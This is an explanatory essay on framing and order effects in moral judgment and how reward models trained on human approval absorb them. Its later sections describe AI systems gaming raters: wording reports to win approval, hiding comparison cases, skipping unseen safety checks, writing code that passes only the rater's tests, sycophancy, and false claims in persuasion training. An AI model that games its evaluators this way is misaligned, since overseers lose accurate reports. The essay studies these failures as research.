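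A cue such as wording may change how strongly people condemn an act even if their verdict stays the same. Andow (2016), in *Reliable but not home free?*, argues that this is a problem for moral philosophy. A philosopher may reject a theory because it conflicts with a strong intuition and keep one that conflicts only with a weak intuition. If the wording determined which intuition felt strong, it also influenced which theory the philosopher kept.

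How often moral judgment goes wrong therefore depends on which judgments are counted. Most people rarely face a dilemma like Footbridge, but they often judge lies and broken promises, where the answer is usually clear. Institutions, however, ask for moral judgments, such as those of a hospital ethics committee, mainly when the answer is unclear, which is when irrelevant cues have the most influence.

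### Agreement about what matters

Some intuitionists rely on intuitions about single features of an act rather than verdicts about the whole act. The philosopher W. D. Ross thought that people know directly only which features count for or against an act, such as keeping a promise or injuring someone. To reach a verdict they must weigh these features, and Ross denied that anyone can know the result. Philip Stratton-Lake, who defends this kind of intuitionism, predicted that framing would not affect intuitions about which features count. He found it hard to imagine anyone denying that killing an innocent person counts against an act.

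*Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?* (Andow, 2017) tested this prediction in six experiments. In one, 98 people read the disease problem. The sure program was chosen by 66% of those who read the "saved" wording and 20% of those who read the "die" wording, a gap of 46 points. Participants also said whether the fate of the other 400 people counted against that program. In the "saved" group, 74% agreed that 400 people "not being saved" counted against it, and in the "die" group, 92% agreed that 400 people "dying" did, a gap of only 18 points.

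An order effect also appeared in the experiment whose question Andow considered clearest. When people judged Switch first, 93% agreed that saving the five was at least one moral reason to act, but only 75% did when they judged it after Footbridge. About a quarter of participants gave inconsistent answers, such as agreeing that saving five lives is a reason to act in one case but not in another. Andow calls most of the effects small and thinks critics of intuitionism now bear the burden of proof. Yet these two 18-point gaps are almost as large as the average gap Demaree-Cotton found for other moral judgments.

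Dabbagh (2021), in *Intuitions about moral relevance*, suspected that many participants had misread the question as asking whether the person should act. He repeated two of Andow's experiments with 427 and 399 people. Some saw the original questions, while others first said what the person should do and then read statements asking them to evaluate one aspect of the act "on its own".

With the new wording, agreement rose from 70% to 90% in one experiment and from 66% to 87% in the other. A similar share of people correctly worked out which of three people was shortest, so most of the remaining disagreement could be due to carelessness. The order effect also disappeared. With the original wording, 91% agreed that saving the five counted in favor of acting in Switch when that case came first, and 62% agreed when it came second. With the new wording, 95% and 93% agreed.

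These results suggest that some apparent instability comes from misunderstood questions. But participants also read in the new statements that saving the five "is a positive aspect" of acting before being asked whether they agreed, which may have prompted the answer. Dabbagh also replaced the six-point scale with a choice between "agree" and "disagree", so it is unclear which change made the difference.

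Even if people's intuitions about what counts morally are perfectly stable, those intuitions decide few cases. Nearly everyone can agree that one death counts against pulling the lever and five rescues count in favor, and still not know whether to pull it. The verdict depends on how people weigh the two, and order and wording affect that weighing more than they affect intuitions about what counts.

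### Irrelevant or merely sensitive to context

The philosopher Joshua May defends moral judgment by arguing that its critics face a dilemma. An influence discredits a verdict only if it is both morally irrelevant and strong, and May argues that few influences are both. For example, a bad smell is irrelevant but has little effect. Whether someone caused harm intentionally has a large effect, but it is relevant. McDonald, Sinnott-Armstrong and two colleagues replied in 2019 that May had underestimated framing effects, and that these effects would pose a problem for his defense even if his estimates were right.

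May's claim holds as a rough tendency, but two effects are clear exceptions. Judging Footbridge first changes people's verdicts about Switch, and rewording the disease problem changes their choices. May could answer that Footbridge helps people notice something relevant in Switch, but that would mean the people who judged Switch first missed it and their verdicts were faulty.

McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)*, treat it as normal that moral judgment is sensitive to context. In their theory, people sort acts into "right" and "wrong" the way they sort objects for a purpose, such as packing a suitcase, and the situation affects which features they notice. The paper describes an experiment in which people were quicker to confirm that a basketball floats after reading about one used when a boat sank than after reading about one worn from use. In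 the theory, categories seem stable only because people practice them, as a frequent traveler learns what to pack.

This may be a good account of how people reach verdicts, but a normal process can still produce mistakes. The sentence about the boat helped people notice a fact about basketballs that holds in any context, whereas an order effect can lead people to opposite verdicts on the same act, which can't both be true. The theory also gives a reason not to rely too much on the stability of strong convictions. If stability comes from practice, people will hold a mistaken verdict they have often repeated as steadily as a correct one.

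### Several cues at once

Experiments usually vary one cue at a time, but someone judging a real case encounters a particular wording, a recent comparison and a known outcome together, and may also be in a bad mood. Demaree-Cotton considers the objection that the effects of these cues add up. If each of four cues had an independent 20% chance of deciding a verdict, the chance that at least one did would be 59% (1 − 0.8⁴). She answers that she knows of no research that has tested how several frames combine.

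The figure of 59% is probably too high for a typical situation because cues can cancel each other out. Suppose people's attitudes toward an act follow a bell curve centered on the dividing line between approval and disapproval, and each cue alone would produce a 20-point gap in approval. If the cues' effects add together and each cue is equally likely to favor or oppose the act, about 20% of people would give different verdicts in two randomly chosen situations. With one cue, the figure would be 10%, since the cue would push the same way in both situations half the time.

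However, a skilled lawyer or advertiser picks the wording, comparison and order to favor the same verdict, so the cues are not random. In this example, changing all four cues from opposing the act to favoring it would raise approval from 16% to 84%.

### How far to trust the research

The case against moral judgment also depends on whether the reported effects are real, and some have turned out smaller than they first seemed. Psychologists once relied heavily on experiments in which disgusting surroundings made people's moral verdicts harsher. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin pooled such experiments in 2015 and, according to McDonald and colleagues, found that the effect is not as strong as many moral psychologists claim, so disgusting surroundings probably change people's verdicts very little.

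Schweinsberg, Madan and colleagues (2016), in *The pipeline project*, give a broader check on moral psychology. One laboratory handed over all ten of its unpublished findings on moral judgment, and 25 research groups repeated the studies before publication. Each finding was tested on between 1,542 and 3,647 people, compared with at most 265 in the original studies. The results were mixed:

- Six findings replicated on every criterion. For example, people saw an animal rights activist caught hunting as more immoral than a big-game hunter.
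- One replicated with a significantly smaller effect. People judged a company that spent more on advertising its charitable gift than on the gift itself more harshly than a company that gave nothing.
- One replicated consistently only in the United States. Americans judged a customer who left a tip in pennies more harshly than one who left less money in bills, but the effect was reversed in the Netherlands.
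- Two failed. Each had depended partly on finding no difference between two conditions, and a difference appeared in the larger samples.

The success rate of six in ten does not apply directly to framing or order effects, because none of the ten findings concerned them. The findings were also not typical of published research. The laboratory volunteered its own work and chose replication teams with suitable expertise and participants, which should have helped the findings replicate. But journals had not selected the findings for striking results.

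Large studies have confirmed that wording changes choices in the disease problem and that people judge Switch more harshly after Footbridge, but they have not confirmed that people judge "you" and "John" differently. Step 3 of Sinnott-Armstrong's argument is therefore well supported for a few heavily studied cases. The evidence that irrelevant cues sway moral judgment in most other circumstances is much weaker.

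## How a system trained on human approval learns these errors

Developers can't ask people to judge every answer an AI system might give, so they often train a reward model on a sample of people's judgments and use its scores for the rest. If those judgments contain a consistent error, the reward model can learn it as part of the standard it uses to score every answer.

### From choices to scores

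If people rate answers on a scale, the reward model learns to predict the average rating, including the effect of any irrelevant cue that sways raters in the same direction.

Developers often collect pairwise choices instead, in which a person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Training then takes five steps:

1. The reward model, usually a language model adapted to output a single number, scores answer A and answer B.
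2. The Bradley-Terry model, which also appeared in the kidney studies, converts the gap between the scores into a predicted probability that a person will choose A: ln(P(A) / P(B)) = score of A − score of B.
3. The training program compares this prediction with the person's actual choice and adjusts the reward model to make that choice more probable. A surprising choice causes a large adjustment, and an expected one causes a small adjustment.
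4. Over many choices, the adjustments balance out once the predicted probability matches the share of people who choose A.
5. Developers train the AI system to produce answers with high scores.

If a reward model gives options A and B equal scores, it predicts that people will split evenly between them. If A scores 1.39 higher, it predicts that 80% of people will choose A, since ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. The gap is the same whether 80% of people firmly prefer A or everyone leans toward it and picks it 80% of the time. And because people can rank the same acts differently when rating them than when choosing between them, a reward model trained on their ratings may rank those acts differently from one trained on their choices.

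### Random error and shared bias

Suppose 80% of people truly prefer A, but 14% of all answers flip at random, about as often as people went against their usual answer in the controversial kidney cases. A then gets the votes of people who prefer it and answer as they meant to, plus those of people who prefer B and slip:

0.80 × 0.86 + 0.20 × 0.14 = 0.716

So 71.6% choose A, and the score gap shrinks from 1.39 to 0.92. A still scores higher, as it would with any flip rate below 50%.

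Random error can still do harm if it is more common on some questions than on others. If 25% of answers flipped on this question, 65% of people would choose A and the gap would be 0.62. An easier question on which 70% prefer one answer and no answers flipped would have a gap of 0.85. The reward model would then assign the larger gap to the weaker preference.

Collecting more ratings reduces sampling error but does not correct a bias that raters share. Suppose two answers are equally good, but the wording of the question leads 60% of people to choose A. The reward model should score the answers equally, but it learns to score A higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With 100 people, sampling error would usually put the learned gap between 0.01 and 0.81. With 10,000 people, the range narrows to between 0.37 and 0.45, which still excludes the correct value of 0.

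Bias can also reverse a ranking, which random flips cannot do at rates below 50%. If 55% of people would choose B when the wording had no influence, the correct gap is −0.20. A bias that adds 0.41 turns this into +0.20, so 55% choose A.

The kinds of instability described earlier would therefore affect a reward model in different ways. Careless slips mostly shrink the gaps between scores. Wording shifts those gaps because every rater reads the same question. A known outcome also shifts them if every rater can see that the surgery failed. The effect of order depends on how developers present the cases. If they always show Footbridge before Switch, the scores reflect the whole shift in judgments of Switch. If they randomize the order, the scores reflect about half of it. Dumbfounding causes a separate problem because a rater's choice records a verdict without a reason. A reward model trained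 on condemnations of Julie and Mark could learn to rely on kinship, secrecy or any other feature that happens to predict them.

The effect also depends on whether the misleading words appear in the question or in the answers. If they are in the question, the reward model may learn to score "pull the lever" higher whenever a question mentions saving people. If they are in the answers, it may learn to score answers that mention saving people higher in general, and an AI system can mention saving people in any answer it writes.

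### Why choices alone cannot separate values from errors

People's choices alone do not contain enough information for a program to work out which ones reflect their values and which are mistakes, so a developer cannot rely on choices alone to remove these biases. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. The result holds even if the program can predict perfectly what a person would do in every situation.

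They describe a person with two unknowns. The reward function, R, represents the person's values. The planner, p, is the way the person turns values into behavior, including every bias and limitation. Together they produce the person's policy, π, which is everything the person would do:

p(R) = π

The program observes the policy π and has to infer both the values R and the planner p that turns those values into π. But for any policy and any values, some planner turns those values into that policy, because a planner can ignore the values and always produce the same policy.

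Suppose Anna approves of pulling the lever in Switch when the question mentions saving five people and disapproves when it mentions killing one. All the rows of the table explain her answers equally well.

| What Anna values | How she turns her values into verdicts |
|---|---|
| Saving the most lives | Well, except that the killing wording misleads her |
| Never killing anyone | Well, except that the saving wording misleads her |
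| Pulling the lever only when someone calls it saving | Perfectly |
| The exact opposite of the previous row | By always choosing what she values least |
| Nothing | By fixed habits that have no connection to values |

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes matters worse here. They measure a theory's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any explanation of Anna's behavior has to contain enough information to reproduce that behavior, and the last three rows contain almost nothing else. The first two are longer because they also have to specify which of her verdicts are mistakes. Swapping a planner and its values for their opposites also barely changes the length, so we can't even tell whether Anna wants a thing or wants to avoid it by choosing the simplest theory.

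This part of the argument is less rigorous than the one-line proof, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest, and argue only that it would not be the shortest in any reasonable language.

Caution doesn't solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result about corrupted rewards. It implies that whatever an AI system does, some set of values that fits the person's behavior would make the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

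The Bradley-Terry model avoids this impossibility by assuming that people's errors are random and more common when two options are close in value. Armstrong and Mindermann call this assumption noisy rationality. They point out that the inference goes wrong when people make the same mistake repeatedly. This happened in the example with the 60% split, where the formula counted a shared bias as a real difference in quality.

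Developers therefore need what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are claims about people's values or errors that cannot be learned from observation alone. Asking Anna whether the wording misled her doesn't remove this need, because her reply is more behavior, and it is evidence only if we assume people are fairly good at recognizing their own mistakes. But the theorem does not show that good assumptions are hard to find. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, which suggests they already share many such assumptions.

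### Showing each case in both frames

Many people assume that two descriptions of the same act deserve the same verdict. This assumption rules out the third row of the table, in which Anna cares about the description itself. It leaves both of the first two rows possible, so a developer would know that Anna made a mistake but not which wording caused it.

A second assumption can fill this gap. Suppose the two wordings shift people's choices by equal amounts in opposite directions. If v is the score gap without any influence from the wording and m is the size of the shift, then:

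gap with the saving wording = v + m

gap with the killing wording = v − m

The average of the two gaps is v, and half the difference between them is m. If 60% approve of pulling the lever under the saving wording and 40% under the killing wording, the gaps are 0.41 and −0.41, so v is 0. If the shares are 70% and 50%, the gaps are 0.85 and 0, so v is 0.42. In that case, about 60% would approve if the wording had no influence.

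The assumption of equal shifts could be wrong. Perhaps the killing wording only reminds readers of a death that the saving wording lets them overlook. In that case the 50% figure is the better estimate, and averaging the two figures would make the estimate less accurate. Developers could check by adding a version that states both results in full, or by showing people their two answers and asking which one they stand by.

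Collecting half of the answers under each wording is not enough to remove the bias from a reward model. In a survey the two halves would average out, but a reward model takes the question as input along with the answer, so it can learn a reward gap of 0.41 for one wording and −0.41 for the other. Developers have to make the model score answers the same way under both wordings, which they could do by copying each person's choice to the other wording. The training data would then contain a 50% split under both, without anyone answering extra questions. The method works only for cues that developers have thought of and that people agree are irrelevant.

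### Framing effects in language models

Several studies have tested whether language models, which developers typically train partly on human approval, give different moral verdicts when the wording changes.

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared language models with people in three experiments. The first presented 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems that set self-interest against the common good to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to four models that have since been superseded (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1).

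The models showed a stronger omission bias, or preference for doing nothing over acting, than people did. In the problems about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the models chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant changing nothing.

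In a second experiment, with 474 people, most of the models were biased toward answering "no". For example, a model might say no both when asked whether to leave an important call to help a roommate and when asked whether to stay on the call. The third experiment, with 491 people, used everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. Changing the form of the question shifted people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points and the four models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

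Elkins and Chun (2026) later found something similar with more models in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*. They gave 16 models 14 dilemmas, such as whether a repairman should rob a store to pay for surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability. The models had to agree or disagree with a statement such as "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store", answering each version 30 times.

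The four smallest models mostly disagreed with whatever they read, agreeing with only 24% of the "should" statements and 23% of the "should not" statements. Because Elkins and Chun counted disagreement with "should not" as support for the act, apparent support rose from 24% with the "should" wording to 77% with the "should not" wording.

Human coders then read 198 responses from all 16 models and found that 39 of the 102 counted as support did not support the act. Their estimate of genuine support, adjusted to represent all the models, was 34% for the "should" wording and 26% for the "should not" wording. This difference is much smaller than the one in the headline figures, though it comes from a small sample. In 13% of the responses, the model's reasoning contradicted its stated decision.

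In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) investigated why a model might say "no" to both "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?". The model might favor the word "no", the option printed last, or rejecting whatever the question proposes. Huang varied these features separately, replacing yes and no with neutral labels such as A and B where necessary. The experiment collected 1.35 million answers to 20 dilemmas from ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, some tested at several reasoning settings.

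Every model showed at least one of these effects, but the combination varied. On a scale from −1 to 1, where −1 would mean always answering "no", Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extra reasoning scored −0.91. The word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this and the printed position for −0.21. GPT-5.6-Luna scored only −0.08 on the same test. With neutral labels, however, it had a pull of 0.42 toward affirming whatever the question asked, the largest of any model, which a test that only reverses the question would have missed.

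Apart from these effects, the models' views were fairly stable. Huang had them rate each course of action on numerical scales, varying the wording and direction of the scale, and the ratings mostly agreed. In another test, models wrote out their decisions in free text and a second model classified them. For a typical model, these decisions correlated at 0.87 with the ratings, and equally strongly with the average of its yes-or-no answers across opposite versions of the question. Showing both frames therefore works as a correction for models too, at least for these dilemmas.

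### Frames that change the story

Yes-or-no questions are a narrow kind of framing. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) rewrote whole scenarios and options from about 24,000 moral, medical, legal and personal decisions. They tested three small open-weight models, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5, each with seven or eight billion parameters. They also measured how often decisions changed after an ordinary paraphrase, a baseline that many framing studies with people lack.

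| What the new version emphasized | Decisions that changed (range across models) | Changed after a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Different values | 36% to 47% | 18% to 22% |
| Short-term or long-term consequences | 23% to 38% | 16% to 23% |
| Vivid detail | 9% to 17% | 11% to 19% |

Emphasizing different values changed about twice as many decisions as paraphrasing did, while adding vivid detail changed no more than paraphrasing. These rates are probably higher than they would be for randomly chosen frames, because Hwang and colleagues designed each frame to push against the model's original decision.

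Some of the frames may also have changed the facts. In one example, "a post with harmful ideology" became "a contested idea raising an open debate". A content moderator could reasonably treat these as different posts. Language models had checked that the rewritten versions kept the facts, and people reviewed a sample of the models' ratings. Still, the example shows how hard it is to change only a story's emphasis.

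Telling the models to be objective raised the overall share of changed decisions from between 22% and 32% to between 51% and 53%. Two coin tosses disagree half the time, so the instruction may have made the answers close to random. Hwang and colleagues reduced the share to between 13% and 21% by altering the models' internal activity to give more weight to each model's professed values.

Extra reasoning seems to help models trained to use it. In Elkins and Chun's study, the largest difference in Grok 4.1's apparent support between any two wordings averaged 47 points without reasoning and 20 points with it. Huang found that substantial reasoning reduced the largest yes-no effects, but some smaller ones remained.

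The narrator's point of view can also affect a model's verdict. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests on 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same after small edits to the text but changed when the story was told from a different point of view. Large studies with people found no reliable difference between trolley cases about "you" and cases about "John". The comparison isn't exact, because someone telling their own story on Reddit may leave out embarrassing facts, and a reader can reasonably allow for that.

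### Ratings, pretraining or prompts

A model can share a bias with people without having learned it from their ratings. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict a huge collection of text that already contains human biases. Developers then fine-tune the model, first on example answers and often on human approval as well. A model may also be sensitive to details of the prompt that no person would notice.

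Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of omission and yes-no biases. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that the version fine-tuned as a chatbot showed both biases strongly. The version with only pretraining did not, and neither did Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. This suggests that something in chatbot training causes the biases.

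Human approval can let an error through even when the raters do not share it. People had no yes-no bias comparable to the model's, so the finding does not show that raters passed on their own biases. Raters may instead have approved of cautious answers, and saying no often sounds cautious. They also usually see one answer at a time, so someone who reads "No, don't leave the call" may find it sensible without knowing that the same model would also advise against staying. Maier told Dolan that rating individual answers is not enough to detect such biases and that developers should test for inconsistent responses.

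Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, found that models with the same pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same fine-tuning data, which seems to conflict with Cheung's conclusion. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own set of example answers and on the other model's set, using three random seeds. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, most of them not about morality. The finding also held for community-made versions of Llama 2 and Mistral.

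The two findings are compatible because Cheung and colleagues asked whether a bias was visible before fine-tuning, while Itzhak and colleagues asked what determines the pattern of biases afterward. For the three biases that Itzhak and colleagues used to choose their models, all the scores before fine-tuning were between −0.03 and 0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1, and some rose as high as 0.5 afterward. Itzhak and colleagues think pretraining creates hidden tendencies that fine-tuning brings out. A pretrained model may also show little bias because it answers questions almost at random.

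Neither study isolates the effect of learning from human approval. Itzhak and colleagues swapped the example answers that models were trained to imitate, but did not vary people's ratings or choices. Cheung and colleagues compared finished models, and chatbot training combines several methods, so their results can't be attributed to human approval alone.

Models' sensitivity to prompts explains at least part of the evidence. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' moral answers changed when the options were labeled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tended to answer "no" whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing. Moral intuitions don't favor one label over another, so raters' moral biases are unlikely to have caused these effects.

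Researchers could separate the explanations by having the reward model score the same answer to the same dilemma under both wordings. If human ratings are the source, the score should change most in the cases where wording changed the raters' own choices most. A general sensitivity to prompts would not produce that match, and it should also change scores in response to labels and paraphrases that have no effect on people.

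Even if a system shows the same biases as its raters, it may have learned them from pretraining text. To rule that out, researchers could train two reward models from the same pretrained model and the same answers, one on people's original choices and the other with each choice copied to both wordings of the question. They could then use each reward model to train a copy of the same AI system. If the system trained on the original choices shows a larger framing effect, the difference must come from the raters. Any framing effect that remains in the other system must have another source, such as pretraining.

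## What happens when a system optimizes for flawed approval

A reward model that is right on average can still train an AI system badly. Training favors the answers with the highest scores, and an answer can score highly because it is good or because something irrelevant about it pleases people. The highest-scoring answers usually benefit from both.

### Choosing the best of many answers

In a simple form of optimization called best-of-N, the system writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Suppose people's approval of an answer is its merit plus the effect of an irrelevant cue, such as flattering wording. The two are independent and follow bell curves centered on zero, with standard deviations of 1 for merit and 0.5 for the cue. (These figures are only for illustration, and the example leaves out random error.)

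In a random answer, the cue adds nothing to approval on average. Approval has a standard deviation of √(1² + 0.5²), or about 1.12. The best of 100 draws from a bell curve is about 2.5 standard deviations above average, so the winning answer's approval is about 2.8 above average. Merit accounts for 80% of the variance in approval, so it contributes 80% of that gain, or about 2.2. The cue contributes the other 0.6, which is more than its own standard deviation of 0.5.

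This is still a good bargain. Choosing on merit alone would have gained 2.5, so the cue costs only about 0.3 in merit.

Optimizing for approval gives worse results if the cues that sway approval are easier to produce than merit. An AI system can often reword a report more easily than it can do a better job, so its answers may vary more in wording than in quality. Cues can also conflict with merit, for example if a report sounds better because it hides a mistake. The table shows the best of 100 answers in each case.

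| Standard deviation of the cue | Correlation between cue and merit | Gain in approval | Gain in merit | Gain from the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 4.3 | 0 | 4.3 |
| 2 | −0.7 | 3.7 | −0.7 | 4.4 |

In the last row, people approve of the winning answer far more than of a typical one, but it is worse than an answer picked at random. In this model, that happens whenever the cue's standard deviation times the strength of the negative correlation exceeds merit's standard deviation.

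Choosing from more answers does not change the proportions. With 10,000 answers, the first row's gains would rise to 3.4 in merit and 0.9 from the cue. This result depends on the bell curves. If a few rare answers had enormous cue effects, the system would choose one once it had written enough answers to include one.

### How training spreads a trait

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved when selection makes an unwanted trait more common. For best-of-N, the result is:

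change in the trait's frequency = N × covariance of the trait with (quantile)^(N − 1)

An answer's quantile is the share of the system's answers that score no higher than it does. Suppose half of a system's answers flatter the user, and that the flattering answers have an average quantile of 0.6 and the others 0.4. Choosing the higher-scoring of two answers then raises the share that flatter from 50% to 60%. As the number of answers to choose from grows, only the top-scoring ones matter, so a trait spreads if it is unusually common among them. Selection can't add flattery if the system never produces any.

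Shapira and colleagues applied this to sycophancy, which they define as endorsing a user's false belief. They added a user's wrong suggestion to factual questions and had public reward models score 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. For 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Best-of-N sampling made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

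Training can spread a trait that raters don't prefer. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a model whose answers tended to be better when they contained the word "AI". GPT-4.1, standing in for human raters, then ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. Between answers with similar content, it chose the one without "AI" 79% of the time. But the reward model learned to give higher scores for the word itself. Choosing the best of 16 answers raised the share containing "AI" from 20% to 60%, and full training raised it to nearly 100%. Hahm and colleagues had created the link between the word and quality artificially, and the effect disappeared when they removed it.

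Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, showed that the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection, also describes this process. After each training step, a trait's average level changes by the covariance between the trait and how much the step multiplies each answer's probability. In their simulation, the reward did not depend on the trait, but the trait still became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when the correlation was negative.

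### What a system could exploit

The description of an act is the easiest cue to change. In the shark story, the last few words of the question changed laypeople's ratings even though everyone had all the facts. An AI agent could likewise report every result and gain approval by ending with the best one. Suppose an agent deletes Anna's old photos to make room for a backup of her work. She may react better to "I deleted the photos, which saved your work" than to "I saved your work, which meant deleting the photos".

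A system that recommends an option can choose what people see before or beside it. People judge pulling the lever in Switch more harshly after reading Footbridge, so a system proposing something like Switch would get more approval by not showing a case like Footbridge first. If it proposed killing one person directly to save many, it would get more approval by showing a less effective alternative alongside, because Landy and colleagues found that people judge direct killing more leniently in a side-by-side comparison.

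Outcome bias can lead raters to mistake good luck for good judgment. Suppose an agent saves time by skipping a safety check that would prevent one disaster in every 200 jobs. A rater who looks at one job and its result will see a success 99.5% of the time. Over thousands of ratings, the agent would learn to skip the check, even though the harm from the disasters may far outweigh the time saved. Hiding the results from raters would help only if they could see that the agent had skipped the check. A system can also produce results that merely look good, such as a program that passes the few tests a rater runs but fails others.

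### Approval without correctness

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, using two reward models for the stories and a simple automatic test for the programs. People had 3 minutes to judge whether each story answer was correct and 10 minutes for each program. Training raised the share of answers that people approved by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed the share that were correct. With one of the story reward models, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% before training to 65% afterward. The trained models had learned to cite selective or invented evidence and to write partly wrong programs that passed the evaluators' own tests.

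Flaws in the setup probably caused much of this. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that the training program had truncated the stories, leaving about 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable. The reward models received the question, the answers and the argument, but not the story. This training could therefore only teach the system to sound right, not to answer correctly.

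Chandna and colleagues repaired one of the three setups by giving a newer model and its reward model the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They did not repeat the tests with human judges or repair the other two setups, and they accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. Together, the two results suggest that training improves whatever the reward model can detect. This is less reassuring for moral questions, because a reward model can check an answer about a story against the text but has nothing comparable to check a moral verdict against.

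A similar problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check. Before the launch, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' ratings and released the update, then began withdrawing it three days later.

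### Training on verdicts and moral arguments

No published experiment seems to have trained a system on people's moral verdicts and then tested whether it learned to exploit human judges' sensitivity to wording, order or outcomes. The closest studies use AI judges or measure persuasion on other topics.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small language models to act as prosecutors in cases from London's historical criminal court. The prosecutor had three turns to convince a juror, played by another language model, and was supposed to use only the evidence supplied. The reward depended almost entirely on how much the juror's stated probability of conviction rose. When that probability started at 10%, training raised the smallest model's average gain from 49 to 86 percentage points.

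Much of the new persuasion was dishonest. The prosecutors made about one false claim per case before training and more than six afterward. Logical arguments were also associated with larger shifts in the juror's opinion, but the reward didn't distinguish honest methods from dishonest ones. False claims go beyond framing because they misstate the facts of the case instead of just describing them differently.

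De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, rewarded a model for making good moral arguments rather than for reaching a particular verdict. They took 156 dilemmas from classic literature and had a small version of Google's Gemma 4 write eight arguments per dilemma from each of five ethical perspectives. The same model then compared the arguments in pairs, in both orders, and the winners received higher rewards. Training made the model more decisive. It wrote "must" and "should" more often, "because" and "though" less often, and gave far fewer indirect answers to people seeking advice.

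| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Accepted the framing of the user's question | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Sided with whoever was telling the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Chose the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became less sensitive to order but more susceptible to another irrelevant cue, and its accuracy on the fables fell. A developer who tested only for order effects would have concluded that its moral judgment had improved. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a system rewarded for reaching a verdict uses the easiest premise available, which is often the one in the user's question.

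The increase in accepted framings is small. The trained model scored that test itself, although scores from a larger Gemma model also showed an increase. Each version of the training ran only once. No person rated the trained model's arguments, so the study can't show whether people would find them more convincing.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports an experiment in which training a model on examples of persuasive text increased how much it changed participants' attitudes (d = 0.30). Further training on preferences between answers made no detectable difference (d = −0.01). That comparison included only about 320 people, so the true effect could still be as large as about 0.2 in either direction. The study was not preregistered, and its topic was persuasion in general, not moral framing.

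Evidence about the raters is limited. Ghafouri and colleagues asked 15 people to rate the harmfulness of two requests, each worded in two equivalent ways. Rewording shifted the mean rating by an average of 17.7 points out of 100 across the two requests, but only one of the two shifts was statistically significant. They report that only about 13% of participants changed either rating by 15 points or more, which is hard to reconcile with such a large average.

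A direct test would be to train a system on one group's verdicts and show its proposals to a second group. Half of the second group would read the system's own descriptions, and the other half would read neutral descriptions of the same acts. If training raised approval only among those who read the system's own descriptions, the system would have learned to exploit the wording.

### Learned tendency or deliberate manipulation

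A system can exploit a judge's bias without representing it. If judges give higher scores to reports that end on a good result, training makes such reports more common. Manipulation is deliberate when the system predicts how a description will affect its judge and chooses the description for that reason.

Anna would be misled equally in both cases, but the remedies differ. Correcting the ratings should weaken a learned tendency, while a system that predicts its judge's reactions may start exploiting another bias, possibly one the developers don't know about.

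A manipulative system and one with a fixed habit also respond differently to new information about the judge. If both learn that Anna prefers blunt reports, the manipulative system should become blunt, while the other should keep ending on the good news. But an honest system might also become blunt, because that is what she wants. A better test therefore uses a judge whose preferences conflict with those of the people the system is supposed to serve.

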